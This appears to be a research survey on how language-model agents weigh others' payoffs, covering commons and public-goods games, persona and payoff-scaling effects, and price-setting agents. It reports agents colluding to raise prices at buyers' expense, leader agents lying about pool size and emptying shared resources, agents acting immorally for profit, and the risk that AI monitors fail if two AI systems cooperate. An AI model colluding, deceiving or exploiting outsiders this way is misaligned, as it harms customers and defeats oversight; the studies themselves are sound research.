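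The models followed extreme instructions much better than moderate ones. In the games, personas with a target *m* of 0 averaged 0.05, and those with a target of 1 averaged 0.93, but target money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 led to nearly identical estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. The effect of an instruction also depended on the game. An instruction to care only about the environment produced an average environment weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the game with a shared stock.

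These departures from the instructions were partly predictable. A version that estimated a model's preferences from some scenarios predicted its choices in others better than a version that assumed the persona's targets, even when both allowed for noise and the other tendencies. Estimates from one game also generally matched those from another about as well as the persona's targets did, or better. The instruments did worse, particularly for the money and environment weights.

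Abels and colleagues then used the model fitted in one game, without adjusting it, to predict choices in another. Its predictions were generally at least as accurate as those that assumed perfect play under the persona's intended preferences. They were most accurate when the model had been fitted in the collective-risk game. The model predicted the balance of payoffs and environmental outcomes less reliably. When fitted in the shared-stock game and applied to the public goods game, it predicted that balance less accurately than the assumption of perfect play did.

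This is fairly good evidence that play in one dilemma helps predict play in the next, but the comparison gives the fitted model an advantage. Perfect play is a lot to assume of a language model, and the fitted model carries over habits, such as repeating the last move, as well as preferences. The high correlations are also partly due to the personas, since even a crude method can tell a wholly selfish agent from a wholly altruistic one.

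### Agents that update their orientation

Some designers let the orientation change as the agent interacts with others. *Beyond Self-Interest* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ASVO agents, which are language-model characters in simulated schools, workplaces and families. Each agent has eight desires, such as comfort, scored from 0 to 10, and a personality type with an expected range of orientation angles. At every step, the agent updates its own desires and estimates those of others. It then calculates an orientation angle whose tangent is the others' satisfaction divided by its own.

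The agent chooses the activity that best satisfies its own desires while keeping the angle within the expected range. If the angle leaves that range, the system changes the prompt to steer the agent back. Lin and colleagues report that this made the characters behave more naturally and more like humans than those in earlier designs.

Despite its name, this angle measures how satisfied others are relative to the agent, not how much the agent cares about them. If the agent's satisfaction is 2 and the others' is 4, the angle is 63 degrees. If the agent's satisfaction rises to 4, the angle falls to 45 degrees, even if its concern for others has not changed. McKee and colleagues' target angle for reinforcement learners also depends on outcomes. The slider can give a competitive person a negative angle, but ASVO cannot, because it adds a constant to keep both satisfaction scores positive. The ASVO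 angle may help keep a character consistent in a simulation, but it cannot be compared with a slider score or used to predict what the agent would give up for someone else.

### Unstable models or unsuitable tests

These mismatches may occur because language models have no stable orientation and produce whatever the prompt suggests. The slider results support this explanation, since reversing a list of options should not change how much an agent cares about others. So does the behavior of Lu and colleagues' selfish agent, which defected on cooperators in one game and returned money in another. If the explanation is right, a better questionnaire would not help predict a model's choices.

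The other explanation is that models behave consistently in interactions, but the instruments measure something else. A question about dividing money between oneself and a stranger may lead a model to give the answer that sounds considerate, while a game with rounds and payoffs may lead it to look for the winning move. This would explain why the models in Abels and colleagues' tests looked generous on the instruments and selfish in all three games. Changing the prompt also changed each model's slider score but had little effect on its play in the centipede game.

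People's slider scores are only weakly related to whether they cooperate in a single game, which also depends on the payoffs. A similarly weak link in a language model would not by itself show a real gap between instruments and games. Abels and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a utility function to choices across many different payoffs, so their finding is stronger evidence of such a gap.

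The second explanation therefore fits the results for strategic games better, though the first fits the slider scores. The consistency across games may still reflect something narrower than a general concern for oneself or others. Abels and colleagues used one description of each game and one wording of each persona, and all partners followed disclosed rules. If rewording the games changed the estimates as much as reordering the slider's options changed the angles, little evidence for a stable orientation would remain. A model can also play consistently by following a fixed rule, as GPT-4o may have done.

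For now, designers should test an agent in interactions similar to those it will face, with payoffs at which an agent following a fixed rule would choose differently from one weighing the trade-off. They also need to repeat the test when the model changes. In the centipede game with an equal split at the end, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the points from the third turn on. Chen and colleagues' policy note proposes that any certificate of an agent's behaviour lapse when its developer changes the model, the prompt or the tools it can use.

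## What decides cooperation in groups of language-model agents

A test of one model's preferences only roughly predicts how several copies of it will share a resource, because agents in a group react to one another and a single agent that takes too much can ruin the outcome for all. A designer who wants more cooperation can try to change the agents' values, but choosing a different model, changing the payoffs or limiting what any one agent can take may work better. Researchers have tested each of these alternatives since 2024.

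### Shared resources and free-riders

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a test for language models that includes the fishing simulation Bharadwaj and colleagues used for their Kantian learners. Five copies of one model share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute, and can talk to one another. Most models used up the resource, often in the first round. Even the best model preserved it to the end in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

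Agents sharing a resource did better when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took too much. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), this prompt also states the exact harvest above which the resource will shrink next month. The agents may therefore have improved because they were given this limit, rather than because of Kantian reasoning about what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

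Stronger models did better in GovSim, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that most models that reason at length cooperate less than conventional ones. In its simulation, SanctSim, agents play a public goods game and choose whether to join an institution that lets members punish free-riders. Conventional models mostly joined, and free-riding fell. Most reasoning models stayed out and contributed less, and they ended up with lower payoffs both individually and as a group. It makes sense for one selfish agent to leave the punishing to others, but everyone is worse off when most agents do this.

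In a third simulation, MoralSim, agents can profit by acting immorally, for example by breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had the highest morality score and Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest, but no model acted morally throughout. Lapses were common in the Prisoner's Dilemma and against opponents that had behaved badly.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the three studies. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) provides the closest evidence on these newer models. It used a pool of money that doubles after each round, up to 120 dollars. In groups of four equals, GPT-5, o3 and three other models kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. Only o4-mini failed often, in three of five runs.

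Better models are only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, never failed either. Borah's game is also easier than GovSim, where agents earn only from what they harvest. In Borah's game, an agent that takes 3 dollars gains 1 point but loses 0.75, because it earns a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. Its net gain is 0.25, while the other three agents lose 2.25 between them. An agent that gives the others' payoffs a ninth of the weight of its own would leave the money, even if it ignored later rounds.

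### Developers and versions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates, measured against other models and programmed strategies, ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the agents knew the game would last ten rounds.

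| Developer | Model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two Haiku models | 39–40% |
| Anthropic | Four larger models | 69–72% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 39% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 57% |

Affonso reports that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or ability to reason. But the developer is still a poor predictor for any one model, since cooperation rates range from 1.5 to 54 per cent among OpenAI's models and from 8 to 57 per cent among Google's. The steady decline that Affonso describes over OpenAI's generations is based only on small models. The Mini versions became much less cooperative, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o Mini.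 An operator that replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5 Mini to save money would therefore lose far more cooperation than one that switched to Gemini 3 Flash.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can have different reasons for cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent through the ninth, but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57 per cent of final rounds, well above the 10 to 20 per cent typical of people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned backwards from the end. Either way, a partner that defects in the last round can exploit them.

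### The size of the numbers

Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change which move is best, so an agent that cares only about payoffs should play the same way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 10,000 games. Two copies of a model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10.

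The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages. They also told each agent it was either cooperative or selfish. In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points. Stakes are small when no penalty is above 1.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest | Persona effect, small stakes | Persona effect, larger stakes |
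|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, although its relative incentives were the same. Averaging the five models' results would hide much of this effect, because some models cooperated more as the penalties grew and others cooperated less.

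The persona had a large effect on most models, but often the opposite of the intended one. At small stakes, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at larger stakes too. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. The story may be partly responsible, since a suspect told to be cooperative might cooperate with the interrogators instead of the other suspect. That would not explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini as the stakes grew. Because of such reversals, a designer who tested a persona at one payoff scale could get the opposite behaviour at another.

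The effect of payoff size on cooperation also depended on the prompt's language. For each model, it was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties while telling the agents to maximise a reward, and this contradiction may explain some of the differences between languages.

Older models have this problem too. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that payoff size and language affected the choices of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and that models tended to defect near the end of a game. Their paper uses the same numbers as the later study but describes them as payoffs, which would make the move it labels as cooperation the selfish one. The labels are correct only if the numbers are penalties, as they are in the later study.

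### Bosses and kings

In the games so far, every agent has the same powers. Borah changed this by giving one of the four agents control over what the others left in the pool. The design follows an experiment with people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, but repeats the game for up to 12 rounds. It has three unequal versions:

- A boss chooses after seeing what the three workers took, but like them can take at most 30 dollars.
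- A king also chooses last and can take everything the three peasants left.
- A king with control of information can also announce a false pool size before the peasants choose.

All four agents ran on the same model, and the prompts encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
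|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah tested five more models and found similar results overall, though Gemini 3.1 Flash, like GPT-4o, survived every run with a king. Compared with groups of equals, the survival rate across all eleven models was 35 per cent lower with a boss, 73 per cent lower with a king and 87 per cent lower with a king who could lie. Each condition had only five runs, but a fall from five successes to none is too large to dismiss as chance.

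Selfishness alone does not explain these collapses. Suppose each peasant takes 15 dollars, which leaves 75. A king that takes all 75 earns 25 points and ends the game, while one that takes only 15 earns 20 points and lets the pool grow back to 120, so it can earn 240 points over 12 rounds. As long as the peasants show restraint, even a selfish king should do the same. But GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 per cent of what remained, and every game lasted one round. The group earned 42 points on average, compared with 1,032 among equals.

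The models also seemed to understand that restraint was the better strategy. In separate tests, the six models in the table chose the sustainable plan over immediate maximum extraction 92 to 96 per cent of the time. o4-mini detected every false announcement by a king, yet its groups lasted only 1.2 rounds on average when the king could lie. The peasants could not stop a king from emptying the pool. Borah's strong correlation between the leader's extraction rate and early collapse (−0.86) therefore results partly from the game's rules.

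Annotators classified 360 samples of the agents' reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. Borah reports that subordinates were "consistently more prosocial" than leaders, but GPT-4o is a partial exception:

| Version | Prosocial reasoning, GPT-4o subordinates | Prosocial reasoning, GPT-4o leader |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | 88% | 78% |
| King | 87% | 90% |
| King who can lie | 88% | 50% |

The fall to 50 per cent suggests that one model can appear to have different values in different positions. The figures are rough, because there were only ten samples for each combination of model, game and role. A figure such as 87 per cent cannot be a simple share of ten, so it probably involves further averaging. A written explanation may also justify a choice without having caused it, so the amounts the agents took are better evidence of how they would treat others.

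### Contributions that ignore the risk

A fixed habit can look like concern for others. Huynh and colleagues tested for this in their collective-risk game, where players may lose their savings if the group contributes less than 120 units. They ran 3,950 games with five models (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and varied the risk of loss from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

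All the models except Grok contributed close to an equal share of the target, about 20 units each, at every risk level above zero. People respond much more strongly to how high the risk is. Under the same rules, human groups in an earlier experiment reached the target in half of their games at a 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

When asked which strategy earned more, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Strong risk aversion might explain steady contributions at every positive risk, but it would not explain why Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the group had already reached the target or could no longer reach it.

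Stating a selfish goal had a large effect in one setting and almost none in another. The table shows the average contribution when the prompt used neutral wording and said that only the agent's own payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
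| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

At a 10 per cent risk, an agent that keeps everything can expect at least 36 units, while one that contributes 20 has at most 20 left. Claude and Gemini still contributed 20 when given the selfish goal. Only Luna contributed a small amount at low risk and a full share at high risk. Each condition had ten games. The researchers tried only one wording of the goal, and other wordings might work better.

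The mix of models in a group also affected cooperation. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target when it was worth reaching. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then stopped. A group that splits the target exactly equally falls short if one member does this, but groups of Claude or Grok agents contributed more than they needed to and so could still reach it.

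An agent that contributes less than its groupmates always earns more, even when the group fails. Qwen therefore tends to spread when the six players in one group copy whoever earns most. In a simulation of this process at 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the researchers chose the models at random. When 30 agents met in randomly mixed groups, selection instead favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

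### Changing the agents' values

These experiments show that the same agents can cooperate or fail to cooperate depending on their surroundings. To see how much values matter, researchers have to change the agents' values while holding the surroundings fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human Values Matter* with CIVA, a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents. They used prompts to strengthen or remove each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and tradition.

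Each day, every agent works at one of three factories and uses about one unit of resources. Agents die if they run out, and they can give resources away or attack one another. By the paper's formulas, 25 agents spread evenly over the factories would produce about 17 units a day and use about 25. The community therefore starts with a shortage, so both generosity and aggression matter.

When no agent valued benevolence, the population soon collapsed. Emphasising power kept the population low, while removing tradition let it grow briefly before it settled. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gap between the community's stable population and the level below which it would tend to collapse. Removing benevolence narrowed this gap from 19.0 to 5.4 agents, and removing power narrowed it to 11.2, so a community is not necessarily safer when its agents have no interest in power.

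The researchers then set the share of agents with each altered value to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Outcomes worsened abruptly when about 25 per cent of agents lacked benevolence, or when about 75 per cent had a stronger desire for power. These thresholds are approximate because the researchers tested no shares in between. A model from Mistral showed similar patterns, but at different thresholds.

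CIVA is good evidence that the values agents are instructed to hold can determine whether their group survives, at least when resources are scarce. It is weaker evidence about the motives behind the outcome, because Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify deception and power-seeking in the logs, and they acknowledge that it may share biases with the agents.

In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (2025), Huang, Zhao and colleagues from Stanford and Microsoft varied the mix of values in groups of 4, 10 and 30 Llama 3.1 70B agents. They gave the agents values through stories about ethical dilemmas, let them talk for 25 rounds and asked each to propose two rules for the community.

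Huang and colleagues had groups of language-model agents write rules. When the agents had no assigned values, nearly 90 per cent of the rules stressed consensus and inclusion. With assigned values, that share fell to 80 per cent, and 16 per cent of the rules dealt with individual rights and fair procedure. The researchers report that mixed groups had deeper conversations and wrote better rules than uniform ones, but that extreme diversity caused instability. The agents had no resources to share and never had to follow their rules, so the study cannot show whether diversity makes groups more cooperative.

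*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the effects of values and models on cooperation. Ten agents share a fishery without being told how their catch or payoff depends on their effort. The researchers hid these rules partly because a model may have learned from its training data how to play familiar games, and good play would then not show that it can work out how to cooperate.

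Each agent began with a short altruistic norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible. Groups were altruistic, selfish or mixed. Agents could then see how others fared, punish one another and vote on a shared norm. Gupta and colleagues ran seven models ten times in each condition, with slow and fast fish growth, for up to 50 rounds. The table shows how much of the variation in survival time each factor explained.

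| Source of variation | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting norms | 2% | 2% |
| Norms affecting models differently | 11% | 4% |
| Differences between runs of the same condition | 81% | 65% |

When the fish stock grew slowly, altruistic norms helped larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever norm they started with. When it grew quickly, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too little and starved, so selfish norms often worked better. Using altruistic norms for every model and fishery would have helped little on average. Results also varied so much between runs that ten runs give only a rough estimate for any one condition.

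The norms had a much smaller effect here than the values did in CIVA, probably in part because the treatment was weaker. CIVA's prompts changed the values agents acted on every day, while Gupta and colleagues gave agents one sentence that they could later revise. The table therefore shows the effect of a group's starting attitude, and stronger instructions could have a larger effect.

How agents made decisions together could matter more than the attitude they started with. Gupta and colleagues tested three of the models without some of the social rules. Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor learn from more successful agents lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only vote lasted 27 rounds, and those among them that started with selfish norms lasted 38. Copying successful agents may have spread overfishing, since an agent that takes too much looks successful until the fish run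 out.

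## Whose payoffs should count

In the fishing games, agents that limit their catch help one another and harm nobody else, because the games contain no outsiders. In a market, however, if the agents of two competing sellers come to care about each other's profit, their customers pay higher prices. A designer who makes agents care about others therefore has to decide whose payoffs should count.

### Two sellers and their buyers

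Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each has an agent that sets the price at either 1 or 2 dollars above cost. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At the low price 400 people buy, and at the high price 300 do. Those 300 would each pay up to 3 dollars above cost, and the other 100 up to 1.50. The table shows what each side gains, in hundreds of dollars.

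| Prices | First shop | Second shop | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| First low, second high | 4 | 0 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Both high | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

For the shops, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, where charging the high price counts as cooperating. In a single round, selfish agents both choose the low price. Agents that weigh each other's profit at least 1/3 as much as their own can keep both prices high. The shops then gain 200 dollars between them, while the buyers lose 350.

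The agents may also give the buyers' total gain a weight of *b*. If the other shop charges the high price, matching it instead of charging the low price costs the agent 1 and the buyers 3.5, and earns the other shop 3. The agent does it only if 3*a* is at least 1 + 3.5*b*. With *a* = 1/2, any *b* above 1/7 keeps the price low. With *a* = 1, *b* has to be above 4/7, so the more the sellers care about each other, the more they must care about buyers to keep the price low. These thresholds also depend on the agent adding up the buyers' losses. If it used the average, it would count a loss of only 88 cents.

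Leaving out concern for the other shop is not enough to protect buyers. When the game repeats, selfish agents can sustain the high price by grim trigger if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. Concern for buyers removes the motive for this once *b* reaches 2/7, because an agent with no concern for the other shop then no longer prefers both shops charging the high price to both charging the low one.

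### Pricing agents that collude

Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and markets are the standard case because they rely on competition to work well. They add that simple algorithms may have no intent to collude, and that existing law may not cover such algorithms. Collusion is also a problem outside markets, since safety methods that rely on one AI system checking another may fail if the two cooperate.

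Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) provided early evidence in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, where Q-learners consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a while, then gradually returned to cooperation. Critics argued that some apparent collusion came from learners that had not explored enough, and that Q-learning takes too long to train for real use. But pricing software has also been linked to higher prices in practice. A study described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found that when German petrol stations adopted it, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations.

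Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested, and rose further under the prompt that repeated the importance of profit than under the one with a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

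To find out why, the researchers reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that such plans affect its choices.

In 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a joint-profit-maximising price of 1.92. The formulas for this market imply that two sellers playing a single round would also charge about 1.79 if each weighted the other's profit two thirds as much as its own. We therefore cannot tell from the price alone whether agents care about each other or fear retaliation. The harm to buyers is the same either way. Moving from the competitive price to the joint-profit price would raise the sellers' combined profit by about 23 units and cost buyers about 39.

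### Markets with several models

Competing firms may use different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets with four sellers, using a low-cost model from each of four developers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-profit price was 2.05. The table covers markets where all four sellers used the same model. The last column shows the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers obtained, where 0 means competitive profits.

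| Model | Average price | Share of collusive gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −15% |

GPT-5 Nano's prices mostly drifted so high that customers left, so its poor profits did not benefit buyers. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices also stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it harmed both them and their customers.

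Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers obtained 92 per cent of the collusive gain, while markets with one seller of each model obtained 2 per cent. The second result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents weakened collusion, but it tested pairs of agents.

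In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price and earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time. Its competitors could therefore exploit it much as a selfish agent exploits an altruist, partly at buyers' expense.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a prompt can prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and almost down to cost. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but left them above the competitive level. According to Lee's summary of *Institutional AI* (2026), where firms chose quantities instead of prices, a ban in the prompt did not reduce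 collusion but outside enforcement did. The models and markets differed, so a prompt's success in one test is weak evidence that it will work in another.

Changing the incentives looks more dependable. Garra's prices fell close to the competitive level when expected damages reduced the sellers' payoffs, and fell further when another seller entered and set random prices. Damages can have the same effect as concern for buyers. In the example with two shops, buyers lose 350 dollars when both prices are high. If each shop expects to pay 2/7 of that loss, or 100 dollars, it gains nothing from the high price.

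### Loyalty to a principal

Agents on the other side of the market raise the opposite problem. Suppose a product is worth 100 dollars to a buyer and the seller can supply it for 60. If the buyer's agent gives the seller's profit half the weight of the buyer's gain, it will accept any price up to 140. At that price the buyer loses 40 and the seller gains 80, half of which offsets the buyer's loss. Even a weight of 0.1 lets the seller charge about 104.

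This is a strong case for loyalty. The money belongs to the buyer, who can still be generous with it afterwards. Any price between 60 and 100 produces the same total gain, so paying more only moves money to the seller. The seller can also have its own agent to represent its interests. Buyers may need loyal agents even more if sellers learn to exploit weaknesses in shopping agents, which *Institutional AI* describes as a form of collusion between platforms and sellers.

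The argument is weaker when the people affected have no agent in the negotiation. Two sellers' agents may serve their principals well by raising prices together. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent agents acting rationally for their principals can produce poor collective outcomes. Counting the payoffs of everyone affected would address this, but the agent would have to know what everyone gains and loses, and it could ruin its principal. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, sellers' agents that counted everyone's gains equally would set prices at cost and make no profit, so few sellers would choose them.

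Several intermediate designs are possible. An agent can put its principal first but give outsiders a fixed minimum weight. No single minimum suits every case. In the collusion example, a weight of 2/7 was enough to remove the motive for collusion, but more than 4/7 was needed when the sellers also cared fully about each other. A designer can also set a limit that concern for others cannot override, such as never accepting a deal that leaves the principal worse off than no deal. The buyer's agent would then refuse any price above 100, although it might still bargain less hard below it. Another option is to forbid particular harms, such as price-fixing, rather than have the agent weigh them.

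A minimum regard for buyers lowers the sellers' profits from collusion, so sellers have little reason to adopt it voluntarily. A law or a market platform would probably have to require it.

### Reading other drivers

A self-driving car also has to deal with outsiders, people whose preferences nobody programmed. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimated other drivers' social value orientation from how they moved, for example when merging or turning left. Including this estimate reduced errors in predicting their paths by 25 per cent. A driver with a high orientation angle is more likely to make room, so the car can plan for that.

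An estimate of another driver's concern for others does not settle how much weight the car itself should give to other drivers' payoffs. A selfish car could use the estimate to pick out considerate drivers and cut in front of them.

The car's decision can also depend on whose delays it counts. Suppose letting someone merge saves that driver 5 seconds but delays the car and each of ten cars behind it by 2 seconds. If the car gives the merging driver half the weight of its own passenger, it lets the driver in, because the weighted saving of 2.5 seconds is more than its own 2-second delay. If it also gives half weight to the people behind, it counts another 10 seconds of loss and keeps going. A car that considers only the driver it is negotiating with may therefore help one person while delaying many others.

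### Cultural collectivism

Individualism and collectivism, in the cultural sense, also concern whose interests count. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) summarises Geert Hofstede's scheme, in which people in individualist societies have loose ties and put personal goals first, while people in collectivist societies belong to close groups that offer lifelong protection in exchange for loyalty. The psychologist Harry Triandis also emphasised that collectivists prioritise the goals of their in-group, the people they regard as their own.

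Cultural collectivism is therefore different from a prosocial orientation. The slider measure records how someone divides money with one unspecified other person. A cultural collectivist might weigh a relative's payoff as heavily as their own, an angle of 45 degrees, and give a stranger's payoff no weight. An individualist might give moderate weight to both the relative's and the stranger's payoffs. A single angle cannot describe these differences, so a designer would need one for each group. The sellers' agents that give weight to each other's payoffs but not to buyers' follow the same pattern as this collectivist.

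People can form an in-group without sharing a family or nationality. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the minimal-group task, in which experimenters assign people to groups at random and ask them to divide resources between two others. People often favour the member of their own group, even though the label means nothing. Language models may also form groups. Lee cites a study by Papachristou and Yuan in which models building networks preferred links to models like themselves.

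How much people share varies widely across societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamalera of Indonesia, and no society behaved as the selfish model predicts. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on working with people outside their families. But participants generally played with anonymous members of their own community, so a high offer does not show how they would treat outsiders.

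### Whose norms an agent should carry

A designer could describe the user's culture in an agent's prompt. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) tested such prompts with GPT-3.5. They built profiles of six small-scale societies from web searches and told the model to answer as a typical member of each. The model then judged possible splits in the dictator and ultimatum games, repeating each task 100 times.

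The profiles changed how the model played. Agents based on the Machiguenga and the Tsimané, who cooperate mainly within families, acted more selfishly than those based on the Aché, who share their catch widely. None was purely selfish. The agent based on the Yanomami kept more for itself as a dictator and proposer than the others did, but it often rejected low offers as a responder.

This shows that a cultural prompt can affect play, but it is weak evidence that the model reproduces a culture. The profiles described how each society shares, and GPT-3.5's training data may have included accounts of the original experiments. No human results existed for the Yanomami, so the researchers had nothing to compare that agent with. A hundred answers from one profile also do not represent a hundred different people.

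Hofstede's scores have a related limit, because they describe differences between countries and a person may differ greatly from the national average. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) therefore uses the scores as soft indicators of communication style instead of fixed labels for people. Designers may also introduce a cultural difference by accident. Huynh and colleagues found that cooperation in a public goods game collapsed faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

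Even an accurate cultural profile would not settle whose norms to follow when a buyer and a seller come from different societies. Each principal can reasonably decide how generous to be with their own money. But people outside the deal never agreed to either side's norms, so their protection should not depend on which culture the prompt describes. Rules that apply to every agent in the market need to set the minimum regard for these outsiders.
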